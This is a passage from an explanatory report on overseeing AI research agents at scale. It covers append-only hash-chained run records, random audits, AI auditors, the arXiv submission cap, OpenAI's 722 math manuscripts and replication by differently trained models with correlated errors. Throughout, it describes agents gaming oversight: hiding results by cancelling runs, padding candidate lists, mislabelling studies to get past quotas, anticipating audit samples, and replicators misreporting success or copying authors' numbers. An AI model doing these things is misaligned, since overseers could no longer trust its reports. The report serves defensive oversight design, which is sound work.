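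### A record that the agent does not write

An agent that keeps its own record can make mistakes in it, even with no reason to cheat. In three of Fujimura's runs, the software condensed the agent's conversation to save space. The agent then mistook an instruction it had already followed for a new one and extended its deadline by up to 260 seconds. Fujimura took all the timings from a separate agent's records. Errors of a few minutes are harmless, but an agent that loses track of its instructions could also lose track of how many analyses it has tried.

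The infrastructure should therefore write the record, meaning the software that starts runs, stores data and returns scores. Each entry would contain:

- the question the run addresses, and the earlier run it modifies
- the exact versions of the model, code, data and settings
- the start time, end time and computing time used
- every score or test result, including those from runs that crashed or that the agent cancelled
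- the reason the run ended, and any paper that reports it

The agent would have to supply some of this, such as its reason for cancelling a run, and the record should mark those parts as the agent's own account. Such labels are still useful. Fujimura's agent marked 54 of the 83 claims in its final papers as exploratory, so readers know to trust those claims less. Cancelled runs need entries because an agent can select its results just as effectively by stopping every run that starts badly as by deleting results.

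One run can contain many analyses, so counting runs is not enough. An agent could write a script that tries fifty statistical models and prints only the best. If a separate evaluator holds the test data, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the record can include a count of every request for a score. When the agent has all the data, the infrastructure has to save the code and its full output, and a reader may still have to work out the number of tests from these.

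The record should also be append-only, so that agents and people can add entries but not change or delete them. Software can make tampering detectable with a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, which changes if anyone alters the file.

1. The software computes a hash for each new entry from its contents and the hash of the entry before it.
2. Anyone who removes or edits entry 40 has to recompute the hash of every later entry, or the chain no longer matches.
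3. The organisation sends the latest hash to an outside body each day, so even someone who recomputes the whole chain can't make it match the copies held outside.

This protects entries in the record only after the software has written them. It can't show that an entry was accurate, or that nobody ran a study on a computer outside the system. An organisation could compare the computing time in the record with the time it paid for, which would reveal large hidden runs but not small ones.

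### Questions that nobody asked

A complete list of runs exposes selective reporting, but agents make many choices before any run begins. Fujimura's agent wrote 77 candidate questions and carried out five studies, so a list of its runs would have left out 72 questions.

The record should include each candidate question, its scores, and, if the agent dropped it, the reason. In Fujimura's case, 17 candidates concerned transport and welfare, materials, or cultural heritage, but none of the five studies did. With a log of candidates, people can see that the agent considered these fields and check whether it dropped the questions because they were poor or because the data were hard to get.

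Logging candidate questions takes little effort, but it changes the agent's incentives. If people judge an agent by how varied its candidates are, it could add questions on neglected fields that it never intends to choose. The share of candidates in each field that become studies is therefore more informative than the number of candidates.

Even a complete log contains only the questions the agents generated. Fujimura's instructions told the agent to start from recent technologies and look for public data, so a question that needed interviews with flooded households would probably not appear even among the discarded candidates. To notice what is missing, people need a list of questions from another source, such as the people the research is meant to help.

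### Cost, secrecy and hazardous content

Keeping the record costs little compared with doing the research. Fujimura allowed each run 10 gigabytes of storage. At two cents per gigabyte a month, an organisation that kept everything from 1,000 such runs a week would add about $200 to its monthly storage bill each week, and after a year the bill would be about $10,000 a month. Chen and colleagues put the cost of their agents at roughly $4 an hour, so producing 1,000 papers at eleven and a half hours each would cost about $46,000 a week. Once the software exists, recording takes no human time per study, though reading the record does.

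Companies have a better objection, which is that competitors could learn from a list of failed runs which approaches to avoid. Disclosing in stages would address much of this concern. A company could publish the number of runs and the latest hash with each paper, give an outside auditor access to the full record, and release the contents a year or two later. Readers could use the number to roughly correct the results for how many runs were tried, and the hash would stop the company from rewriting the record before its release. US law already allows sponsors of some clinical trials to delay reporting results. Without an auditor, outsiders would have to trust the company's count.

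Some records are dangerous to publish at any time. The failed runs of a project on dangerous viruses, or on ways to get past a model's safeguards, could save an attacker months of work. For these, the public entry could give only the date, the broad research direction, the computing time and the hash, while a small group of vetted reviewers reads the rest. The organisation should publish how many entries it withholds in each research direction. Otherwise, agents or managers could hide merely embarrassing runs by labelling them hazardous.

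## Checking a record too large to read

A complete record of agents' runs protects the research agenda only if someone reads enough of it to notice a problem. The team with 40 hours a week can't read the records of 1,000 studies, but it can limit how much the agents submit, audit a random sample, compute statistics over the whole record, or have other AI systems read it.

### Two papers a month

arXiv is the world's largest archive of preprints, which are papers that researchers share before peer review. Its volunteer moderators don't review papers in depth, but they look at each one to see whether it is original research of interest to its field. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two new submissions per calendar month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could produce independent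 papers, and that AI tools have put that limit in doubt. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the latter generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) puts the number of moderators at 150 to 300, so each had roughly 135 to 270 submissions to look at in September. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up much of the moderators' time. Other authors then wait days or weeks. According to The Insider, rejected papers also count towards the cap because moderators spend time on them too.

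The cap has not yet reduced total submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4% more than in September. One month is weak evidence, and submissions might have risen faster without the cap. But the cap doesn't limit how many people can submit. Each paper also counts only against the person who uploads it, and the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the rule by having different co-authors submit.

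Hahnel (2026) argues in *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?* that overloaded moderators don't prove that more publishing is bad. He imagines 1,000 papers with 100 useful contributions growing to 100,000 papers with 1,000. The useful share falls from 10% to 1%, but there is ten times as much useful work. He concedes that someone has to find the useful work, and that authors can make claims while leaving most of the checking to others. In his example, a reader who picked papers at random would have to read about 100 to find a useful one, instead of ten.

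A cap also forces authors to choose which papers to submit. A researcher whose agents finish twenty papers in a month can submit only two, and the other eighteen may never appear anywhere. An organisation that caps its agents' papers should keep the record of their runs unlimited, or the cap will hide results that disclosure was meant to reveal.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They form 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes alternative proofs or consequences. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure and used computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro on average.

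Software can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* says that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to check whether the formal statement matches the claim in the paper and whether the result is new or important. Without a Lean version, they have to check the proof as well. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI noted about an earlier set of problems that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review.

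Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the company said its own audit found the problems, and a representative estimated that about half the results came out without full verification. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* instead credits researchers with finding errors, and reports that the papers were still awaiting independent scrutiny in mid-October. One specialist spending a week on each family would need more than seven years to check them all.

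OpenAI disclosed part of what a reader needs to know about failed attempts. When it released ten proofs in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't said how many problems the model had failed to solve. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI has since given the model roughly 4,000 problems, published statistics on the attempts, and released the results it judged significant enough. But it does not appear to have released the failed attempts this time either, so readers can't tell which problems the model failed to solve and which it solved with results OpenAI considered too minor to publish. OpenAI also withheld the prompts and the model's name, although Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says OpenAI's advisory panel of mathematicians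 had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind such results.

Hidden failures do less damage in mathematics than in statistics, because a correct proof remains correct however many other attempts failed. They still matter for the research agenda, because a mathematician who sees only the successes can't tell which kinds of problem the model is bad at, and those problems may be the ones that most need people.

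### Random audits

People can check a large collection without reading most of it. Suppose a fraction *p* of studies contain a violation, meaning a breach that a careful auditor could find in one study's record, such as an unreported run. If the team audits *n* studies at random, the chance of catching at least one violation is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The total number of studies doesn't appear in the formula, because each draw has the same chance of hitting a violation whether the agents completed 1,000 studies or 100,000. (This is slightly wrong, because the team won't audit the same study twice. With *p* at 5%, 95% confidence requires exactly 57 audits for 1,000 studies and 59 for 100,000.) The table assumes that an audit takes 40 minutes and that the team can do 60 a week.

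| Share of studies with a violation | Audits for a 95% chance of catching one | Hours | Weeks of the team's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 19 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 59 | 39 | 1 |
| 1% | 299 | 199 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,997 | 50 |

Auditing therefore works well against common violations but badly against rare ones. If 5% of studies contained violations, the team could detect the problem within a week, but it would have less than an hour left for anything else. Thirty audits a week would take 20 hours and give the team a 79% chance of catching at least one violation in one week and a 95% chance over two. If the rate were 0.1%, a week's 1,000 studies would contain one violation, and the team would have to audit 950 of them to be 95% sure of finding it.

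If referees had checked 59 of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts at random and recognised every fault in them, they would have had a 77% chance of finding at least one of the 17 that OpenAI withdrew or revised. They would have had only a 23% chance of finding at least one of the three withdrawn manuscripts.

The arithmetic depends on three assumptions. The first is that the sample is random, which it won't be if people audit whatever looks interesting or agents suggest what to check. The second is that agents can't predict the sample. If they know that people audit only the largest studies, they can follow the rules in those and break them elsewhere. The third is that agents can't change a record after learning that it will be checked, so the software should freeze each study's record before it draws the sample.

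The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every violation they examine. If they spot only a fraction *s*, *p* becomes *ps*. At the detection rates that Luo and colleagues measured for post-hoc selection, a language model would have to audit 88 full records, or 186 papers alone, to be 95% sure of catching at least one violation when the violation rate is 5%.

Even if 59 audits find nothing, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 5%, or 50 studies a week. Any particular study among 1,000 has only about a 6% chance of being sampled, so the team should separately audit studies whose results it is about to act on, along with those that many others build on. In OpenAI's collection, auditing one manuscript could have exposed the fault in three.

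### Sound studies and a lopsided agenda

Suppose all 1,000 of the environment agency's weekly studies are sound, but 80% of them concern wetlands. An auditor who judges each study on its own merits will pass all 59 in the sample, and would pass the other 941 too. Recording the topics of the 59 sampled studies would be enough to tell 80% from the charter's 30%, but software can count the topics of all 1,000 with almost no effort.

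arXiv's own figures illustrate this. The Insider reports that submissions in the artificial intelligence section grew more than sixfold in two years, while the total doubled. (Gault gives the sixfold figure for all of computer science.) That section's share of the archive therefore more than tripled, which no moderator could have discovered by judging papers one at a time. It doesn't follow that AI captured anyone's agenda, since many researchers have chosen to work on AI.

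The counts in the next table are invented. They show how the agency might monitor its agenda if its charter gives 50% of studies to flood defence, 30% to wetlands and 20% to other questions. For simplicity, every study uses the same amount of computing time.

| What the agency counts | Week 1 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Flood defence, wetlands and other, as filed by agents | 500, 300, 200 | 500, 300, 200 |
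| The same studies, correctly labelled | 490, 310, 200 | 320, 480, 200 |
| Studies filed under flood defence that use satellite maps, river models, engineering tests and interviews | 200, 150, 100, 50 | 425, 50, 20, 5 |
| Effective number of methods in those studies | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Human-proposed questions that agents dropped | 10 of 40 | 34 of 40 |

The agents' own labels match the charter exactly in both weeks, because the software blocks any direction that has used up its share. But by week 12, the agents have filed 180 wetland studies under flood defence. The team can detect this by checking a random sample of the 1,000 labels. In a sample of 60, it should find about 11 wrong ones.

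The effective number of methods measures diversity. If *pᵢ* is the share of studies that use method *i*, the Shannon entropy is:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

The effective number is *e*^*H*. It equals 4 if four methods are equally common and 1 if every study uses the same method. Researchers also use entropy to measure how varied agent teams' ideas are. Here, all four methods are still in use in week 12, but they offer less variety than two equally common methods would.

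The agents dropped 25% of the human-proposed questions in week 1 and 85% in week 12. They may have had good reasons, such as a lack of data, so people need to read the explanations. This remains feasible even when agents complete a very large number of studies, because the number of explanations depends on how many questions people propose.

These statistics, unlike reading, get more precise as output grows. If wetlands' true share is 30%, chance alone will typically move the observed share by up to nine points either way among 100 studies, but only three points among 1,000. The agency should compare each week with the charter rather than with the previous week, because a drift of one point a week could look like chance each time but would add up to 12 points over 12 weeks.

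Statistics can still miss a shift that nobody thought to count. A count by topic would have made Fujimura's five studies look varied, even though most of them relied on satellite embeddings. It would help to count methods, data sources and places too, but more statistics produce more false alarms. Twenty independent statistics, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given week, would raise about one false alarm a week. Counts also can't show whether people chose a change, so the agency needs a dated record of its own decisions to check whether someone decided to expand satellite mapping or the agents drifted into it.

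### AI summaries and AI auditors

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, says in RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* that nobody can go through all of each day's new papers without AI tools that pick out the most valuable. Using such tools is practical, but it gives them much of the control over which results people see.

Summaries tend to make results sound more general than they are. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee examined ten language models' summaries of scientific texts, 4,900 in all. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human ones, and asking the models to be accurate did not solve the problem. A summary could turn a finding that a method worked in three river basins into a claim that it works in general, giving a manager an unjustified reason to fund more of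 it.

AI auditors have a mixed record too. Also in 2025, Guijin Son and colleagues gave models 83 published papers containing 91 known errors, all serious enough for a correction or retraction. The best model found 21% of them, and only 6% of the problems it reported matched a known error. The auditor in Luo and colleagues' tests did much better when it had logs and code, but it wrongly flagged many sound projects.

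These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and today's models probably do better. Hahnel agrees with the economist Lionel Page that people shouldn't assume AI will keep getting better at writing papers but not at checking them. Evidence on the newest models is thin, though. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* describes how Melissa Lee, writing in The Conversation, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's prominent results and got the answer that it was a serious hallucination. An expert would still have to settle whether the proof or the model was wrong.

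Even an unreliable AI auditor can save time if people use it only to choose which studies to check. Suppose 5% of the week's 1,000 studies are flawed and the auditor performs as well as the one in Luo and colleagues' tests. It will flag 39 of the 50 flawed studies and 285 of the 950 sound ones. Checking all 324 would take 216 hours. But 12% of the flagged studies are flawed, so the team needs only 24 random audits among them for a 95% chance of catching at least one flawed study. That takes 16 hours, compared with 39 hours if the team picks at random from all 1,000. The team should also audit some unflagged studies, because the auditor missed 11 flawed ones and could be missing the same kind every week.

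AI auditors are more useful when people can quickly confirm what they find. An article in ScienceAlert suggests having AI check whether every cited paper exists, and having a person look at the suspicious ones. An auditor that finds an unreported run could similarly point to its log entry. An AI's judgement that a research direction is promising is much harder to confirm without doing the reading the AI was supposed to replace.

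A summary can also repeat the framing it was meant to check. A model that summarised only the first abstract of Fujimura's wetland paper would keep the abstract's emphasis on the largest estimate, and a digest of 1,000 such abstracts could make a weak research direction look strong. A second model may not help if it reads the same abstract or if the two models make correlated errors.

The summariser should therefore work from the run record as well as the paper. Ordinary software can report how many runs the agent made, how many failed, which planned conditions are missing from the abstract, and the smallest and largest estimates. The model can then explain these details in a fixed format that starts with the planned main result rather than the most striking one. People can check a random sample of summaries against the underlying records, calculating the sample size as they would for any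 other audit. If a summary takes ten minutes to check, 59 would take about ten hours.

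## Replication by differently trained models

An auditor might confirm that an agent followed its plan and reported every run, but the study could still be mistaken. Only repeating some of the work will show whether the result can be reproduced. The original model could easily repeat its own studies, but it would probably make many of the same mistakes again. A model from another developer, trained on partly different data and by different methods, might avoid many of them.

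### Four ways to repeat a study

Suppose an agent reports that a new way of placing training points helps map small wetlands from satellite images. A second model could check this claim in four ways, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What the second model does | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-computation | Runs the original code on the original data | Numbers that don't match the paper, or missing files | Mistakes in the code, data or reasoning |
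| New implementation | Writes its own code from the paper's description | Programming mistakes, and choices the paper doesn't mention | Faults in the data or the design |
| New data | Tests the same claim on other wetlands | Results that were luck, or that hold only in the original regions | Whether the claim was worth testing |
| Fresh choice of question | Starts from the research area and picks its own question | Questions that depend on which model did the choosing | Whether people picked the right area |

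The stronger checks generally require more resources, and a failed check is harder to interpret. If the original code no longer gives the reported numbers, something is wrong with the paper or the files. If the claim fails in new regions, the original result may have been luck, the new regions may differ in a way that matters, or the second model may have made a mistake.

### How often agents succeed

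Agents are now good at rerunning published code that is known to work. The CORE-Bench benchmark tests this on papers that humans have already reproduced, and *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models have effectively saturated it.

Salunkhe and colleagues built a harder test from 100 machine-learning papers presented at a 2025 conference. For each paper, they set in advance one result to reproduce, how close the agent had to get, and a computing budget. The agents had to install the software and plan the experiment themselves. Each of four agents tried every paper once. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers whose authors had released their code, data and trained model, and 27% of those where it had to train the model itself. When agents had to write the code from the paper's description, the best rate was 15%. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a human effort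 that reproduced 162 of 255 machine-learning papers (64%) without the authors' code, though those were different papers.

Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the best current models might do better. No human tried to replicate the same papers. In 76 runs the agent followed the method faithfully but still missed the reported number, and nobody knows whether the error was in the agent's work or in the paper.

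Other failures were clearly the agents' fault. In the most common kind, the agent implemented the method without checking any part of it against the paper's figures. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so a bigger budget would not have helped much. In nine runs, the agent repeated a number from the authors' files. The agents' verdicts were also unreliable. MiniMax-M2.7 marked 43 of its runs as successful, but a separate auditing model judged only 10 successful. DeepSeek-V4-Flash marked 19 as successful, and the auditor judged 27 successful. An organisation therefore has to check the replicator's logs as well as the original study's.

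The best evidence on replication with new data comes from the social and behavioural sciences. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) used 39 published claims that human teams had already retested on new data, of which 20 had held up and 19 had not. An agent built on GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the human teams on 77% of the claims. Always answering that the claim holds would have matched the human verdict on 51%. With three other OpenAI models, the agent matched it on between 49% and 67%.

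Nguyen and colleagues supplied the new data for these verdicts. When the agents had to find suitable data on the web, the best ones found every source they needed for only 3 of 19 studies. The GPT-5 agent also agreed with the humans less often when it had to write its own code.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an older comparison with people from PaperBench, where agents replicate machine-learning papers from scratch. On a subset that people also attempted, the best agent of early 2025 scored 27% and the people scored 41%. A standard leaderboard for agents has adopted ReplicatorBench, according to the Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026), so results for newer models on social science claims may follow.

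With success rates this low, a failed replication is only weak evidence against the original study. Suppose 80% of an organisation's studies are sound, and a replicator confirms 15% of the sound ones and 1% of the others. A study it confirms is then 98% likely to be sound, while one it fails to confirm is still 77% likely to be sound, only slightly below the initial 80%.

### The same data, different conclusions

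Two competent replicators can disagree even when neither makes a mistake. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave agents a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and left the rest of the analysis to them. The three hypotheses were that football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, that AI assistance slows programmers down, and that people who watch more television news hold policy views that match their stated ideology more closely.

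Bertran and colleagues collected 4,946 analyses from four models made by two developers, and an auditing model judged 67% of them valid. Even the valid analyses conflicted, with some finding a positive effect for television news and others a negative one. The agents had differed in how many background variables they controlled for, which kind of regression they used, how they calculated standard errors, and how they combined the survey years.

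The wording of the instructions also affected the conclusions. Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was probably false and told others to search hard for evidence in its favour. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between these groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The auditor narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Telling an agent only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

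An organisation should give replicators neutral instructions, run each replication several times with more than one model, and report the spread of results. A wide spread may mean that the original paper did not describe important choices. Bertran and colleagues tested this by giving agents the written specification of one human team that had analysed the referee data, and the agents' estimates clustered around the team's own. However, a replicator that follows a detailed specification also repeats any mistake in it.

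Every agent in this study received the same question, so the results show how much models differ in analysis, not in what they would choose to study.

### When two models share a mistake

Suppose each of two models reaches the wrong yes-or-no conclusion with probability *e*. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always err together. The probability that both are wrong is:

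*e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared causes. If *e* is 0.2, both models are wrong 4% of the time when *ρ* is 0 and 12% of the time when it is 0.5. The table applies this to 1,000 studies that one model conducts and the other repeats.

| *ρ* | Both right | They disagree | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 640 | 320 | 40 |
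| 0.25 | 680 | 240 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 720 | 160 | 120 |
| 1 | 800 | 0 | 200 |

As *ρ* rises from 0 to 0.5, agreement between the models rises from 68% to 84%, but the number of mistakes that both make triples. A manager who looked only at agreement would think that things were improving.

Adding more models may not help much. Suppose that on half of all questions every model gives the same answer, right or wrong, and on the other half they err independently. Each pair then has a *ρ* of 0.5. If *e* is 0.2, the chance that all the models are wrong is 12% with two models and 10.4% with three, and it never falls below 10% however many the organisation adds.

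John Knight and Nancy Leveson studied the same problem in ordinary software in 1986. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence task, and Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million test inputs. Each program failed on only about 700 inputs on average. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. Some parts of the problem were harder, and different programmers got them wrong.

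A second program was still worth having. By the published counts, a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, roughly one-fiftieth as many as a single program failed on. If failures had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. These figures imply a correlation of only about 0.02. When errors are rare, programs seldom fail together by chance, so even a slight correlation accounts for nearly all the shared failures.

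### How alike language models' errors are

Errors also overlap across language models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

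These figures aren't values of *ρ*, because they don't measure how often two models are wrong together. The study's closest measure to *ρ* comes from 20 models that rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. Kim and colleagues subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and found that the differences correlated at about 0.65 between models. This probably overestimates shared error, because any quirk in the human rating affects both models' differences.

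Using models from different developers reduced shared errors only a little. After accounting for accuracy and other features, two models from the same developer gave matching wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than two from different developers on the first question set, and 2 points more often on the second. More accurate models had more similar errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from an existing measure called error consistency. If *c*ₒ is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and *c*ₑ is the share expected by chance from their accuracy, then error consistency is:

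*k* = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ)

Two models that are each right 80% of the time should match on 68% of questions by chance. If they match on 84%, *k* is 0.5. When both models err equally often, *k* equals *ρ*.

Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when compared only with models from other developers. When models graded one another's answers, they gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and accuracy explained only part of this. A reviewer from another model family could therefore still be lenient about errors it shares with the original agent.

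Both studies used models from early 2025 or before, and mostly multiple-choice questions. Open-ended research leaves more room for models to differ, so the correlation could be lower there, but it could also be higher if it has kept rising with model accuracy. The next-model protocol has the same weakness, since a new model may share its predecessors' errors.

An organisation can measure the overlap itself. It could give each candidate replicator a few hundred old studies with known faults, calculate *k* between that candidate and the model that does the research, and pick an accurate replicator with a low *k*. These results would be a better guide than the developer's name. An organisation can also put too much weight on difference, because a model that makes unusual mistakes may simply make more of them.

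### Ten agreeing studies

Bowkis and colleagues argue that shared errors could lead people to deploy a dangerous AI system even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. In their example, ten papers all support a new model's safety. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If the papers are either all correct or all wrong half of the time, and independent otherwise, that chance is about 10%. Someone who assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of about a million, even if they had the right error rate for each paper.

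They trace the correlation to three sources: agents share weights, training data and methods; human reviewers share biases; and the research itself shares assumptions and techniques. Using different model families partly addresses the first source but not the other two. If all ten papers measure honesty with the same flawed questionnaire, replicators built by ten different developers will reproduce the flaw when they use that questionnaire.

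Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents' errors to be harder to spot than human ones. Training on human approval tends to remove only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal, in a file named "scheming_test.py". The file name could then reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

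One reply is that human scientists share errors too. Bowkis and colleagues concede that later work exposes these errors in most fields, though in alignment it might come too late. They also concede that many of the errors agents make today are fairly easy to catch. If agents make different mistakes from people, human and AI reviewers together should catch more than either would alone, which is an argument for mixed review rather than against automation.

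An organisation can also measure correlation, at least for known kinds of error. If it finds a *ρ* of 0.5, it can treat ten agreeing papers as much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. This doesn't help with a shared assumption that nobody has questioned, because nobody would know to test for it. The argument therefore seems right about how to combine evidence, though it is less certain that agents will do worse than people. The argument gives the organisation a reason to vary its methods and assumptions as well as its models.

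### What the checks changed in Fujimura's runs

Two models checked the research agent's work in Fujimura's study. A critic from the same developer and model family as the agent commented on the candidate questions before the main work began. A reviewer from a different developer examined the finished draft and its records.

The reviewer re-ran the agent's own code for all five drafts and reproduced the reported numbers. In one case, the regenerated paper was byte-for-byte identical to the submitted one. Every draft would have passed if the reviewer had only re-computed the results. But the reviewer also made 40 findings, of which the agent adopted 29 in full and 11 in part.

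The reviewer's most serious findings were about interpretation. In the tree-cover study, the correction being tested had very little to correct, so its failure to help was largely predictable. In the temperature study, much of the result followed from the mathematics. The Swiss crop study used the same database of farmers' declarations both as the truth and as the labels for checking it. The reviewer found these problems by reading the paper alongside its plans and records. Reimplementing the same design would probably not have revealed them.

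It is less clear how much the review improved the papers. An agent that adopts every finding might be recognising good criticism or just deferring to reviewers. Other AI models rated the final papers but not the first drafts, so their ratings can't show whether the review helped. Fujimura also made no runs without a reviewer for comparison.

The critic made 119 points over the five runs, and the agent adopted 89 of them at least in part. Only 35 concerned the questions the agent went on to study, but these improved the designs. In the Swiss crop study, the agent had planned to calibrate and test its method with the same classified map. The critic objected that both steps would share the map's errors, so the agent switched to the farmers' declarations. In the tree-cover study, the agent began counting false alarms and misses instead of measuring how smoothly the satellite data changed. In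 the study of small wetlands, it added a control that used only images.

None of this changed which question the agent chose, partly because the rules limited the critic's influence. The reviewer came in even later, after the agent had spent six to twelve hours on the question.

### Replication inherits the question

A replicator takes its question from the study it repeats. Four of Fujimura's five papers would still be about satellite embeddings even if models from five developers confirmed every result. If the environment agency's agents complete 800 wetland studies and 200 others, replicating a random tenth adds about 80 wetland studies and 20 others. The agency becomes more certain of its results, but its agenda remains just as lopsided.

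Replication could even make the agenda narrower. In Salunkhe and colleagues' test, the best agent's success rate was nearly three times as high for studies whose authors had released everything as for those whose authors had released no code. An agency that funded the directions whose results replicated most often would therefore tend to favour those with open code and data, even if results in other directions were equally sound. Agents already lean towards directions with open code and data because those directions are easier to study.

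To test the choice of question, people have to start the replication earlier, before anyone has chosen one. Several model families propose questions for the same area, and people compare the lists:

1. People describe the area in a sentence or two, such as reducing flood damage along a particular river, without naming data or methods.
2. Models from four developers each write 15 questions in a fresh session, and repeat this twice. No model sees any other list.
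3. People who know the area write their own short list before they see the models' lists.
4. Software merges near-duplicates and counts the topics, methods and data sources in each list.
5. People compare the lists and decide which questions to study.

The repeated sessions show how much one model's lists vary by chance. If lists from different developers' models differ no more than this, changing the model would probably not change the agenda. The next table shows invented examples of results the agency might get.

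| Question | Families that propose it | On the human list? | What it might mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can satellite data improve flood maps? | 4 of 4 | Yes | A good question, or a habit that people and models share |
| Can open river data improve daily forecasts? | 4 of 4 | No | People overlooked it, or the models like it because the data are easy to get |
| Which old drainage pumps should the agency replace first? | 1 of 4 | Yes | The choice of model decides whether anyone studies it |
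| Why do some households ignore flood warnings? | 0 of 4 | Yes | All the models have the same gap |

Agreement between model families is weak evidence that a question is good, for the same reason that it is weak evidence that an answer is right. The test of materials science hypotheses described earlier also showed that mixing models adds only a little variety. The human list is essential because comparing models can't reveal a question they all miss.

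Fujimura's development runs offer a small precedent. Two models received the same hint about societal problems, and only one of them concentrated on Japan. He didn't set this up as a comparison between model families, and each model wrote only one list under those instructions. Still, people could find this kind of difference within an hour, and no replication of the finished studies would reveal it.

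### The cost for 1,000 studies

The estimates below cover the 1,000 studies that the agency's agents complete in a week. They assume that an agent costs $4 an hour, as in the alignment experiments described earlier, and that a person needs half an hour to look into each failure or disagreement.

| Check | Computing cost a week | Human hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Re-computation of every study | $2,600 | 10 |
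| New implementation of every study | $12,200 | 80 |
| New data for every study | $46,000, plus the data | 920 |
| Monthly comparison of question lists | $35 | 2.5 |

For re-computation, the estimate uses the 39 minutes that Fujimura's reviewer averaged and assumes that 2% of studies fail to reproduce. A new implementation costs $12.21 per attempt, the average in Salunkhe and colleagues' test, though the strongest models would cost more. If both models err 20% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they disagree on 160 studies. Testing a claim on new data should take about as long as the original study. It also takes 840 hours of human time if agents fail to find data as often as they did in Nguyen and colleagues' test and a person spends an hour finding it each time.

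The list comparison covers the agency's three headings: flood defence, wetlands and other questions. Each month, people spend six hours writing their own lists and four and a half hours reading and discussing the models' lists. If output doubles, this time stays the same, but the human hours for the other three checks double.

The 80-hour figure for new implementations is optimistic. If the second model could reproduce only 15% of studies, as the best agent did without the authors' code, people would need 425 hours to look into the 850 failures. People would also have more to check if the two models' errors were unrelated. The models would then disagree on 320 studies instead of 160, and people would need 160 hours to find out which model was right.

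The team has only 40 hours, so it can't follow up on new implementations of all 1,000 studies. It could have agents re-run the code of every study, which would take 10 hours of the team's time, and order new implementations of 60 chosen at random. Under the same assumptions, the models would disagree on about ten of the 60. Following up on those would take another five hours, and the computing would cost about $730. The team should also order new implementations of any study whose result it is about to act on. For those few, finding new data may be worthwhile too.

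## Directions chosen by people and changed on a schedule

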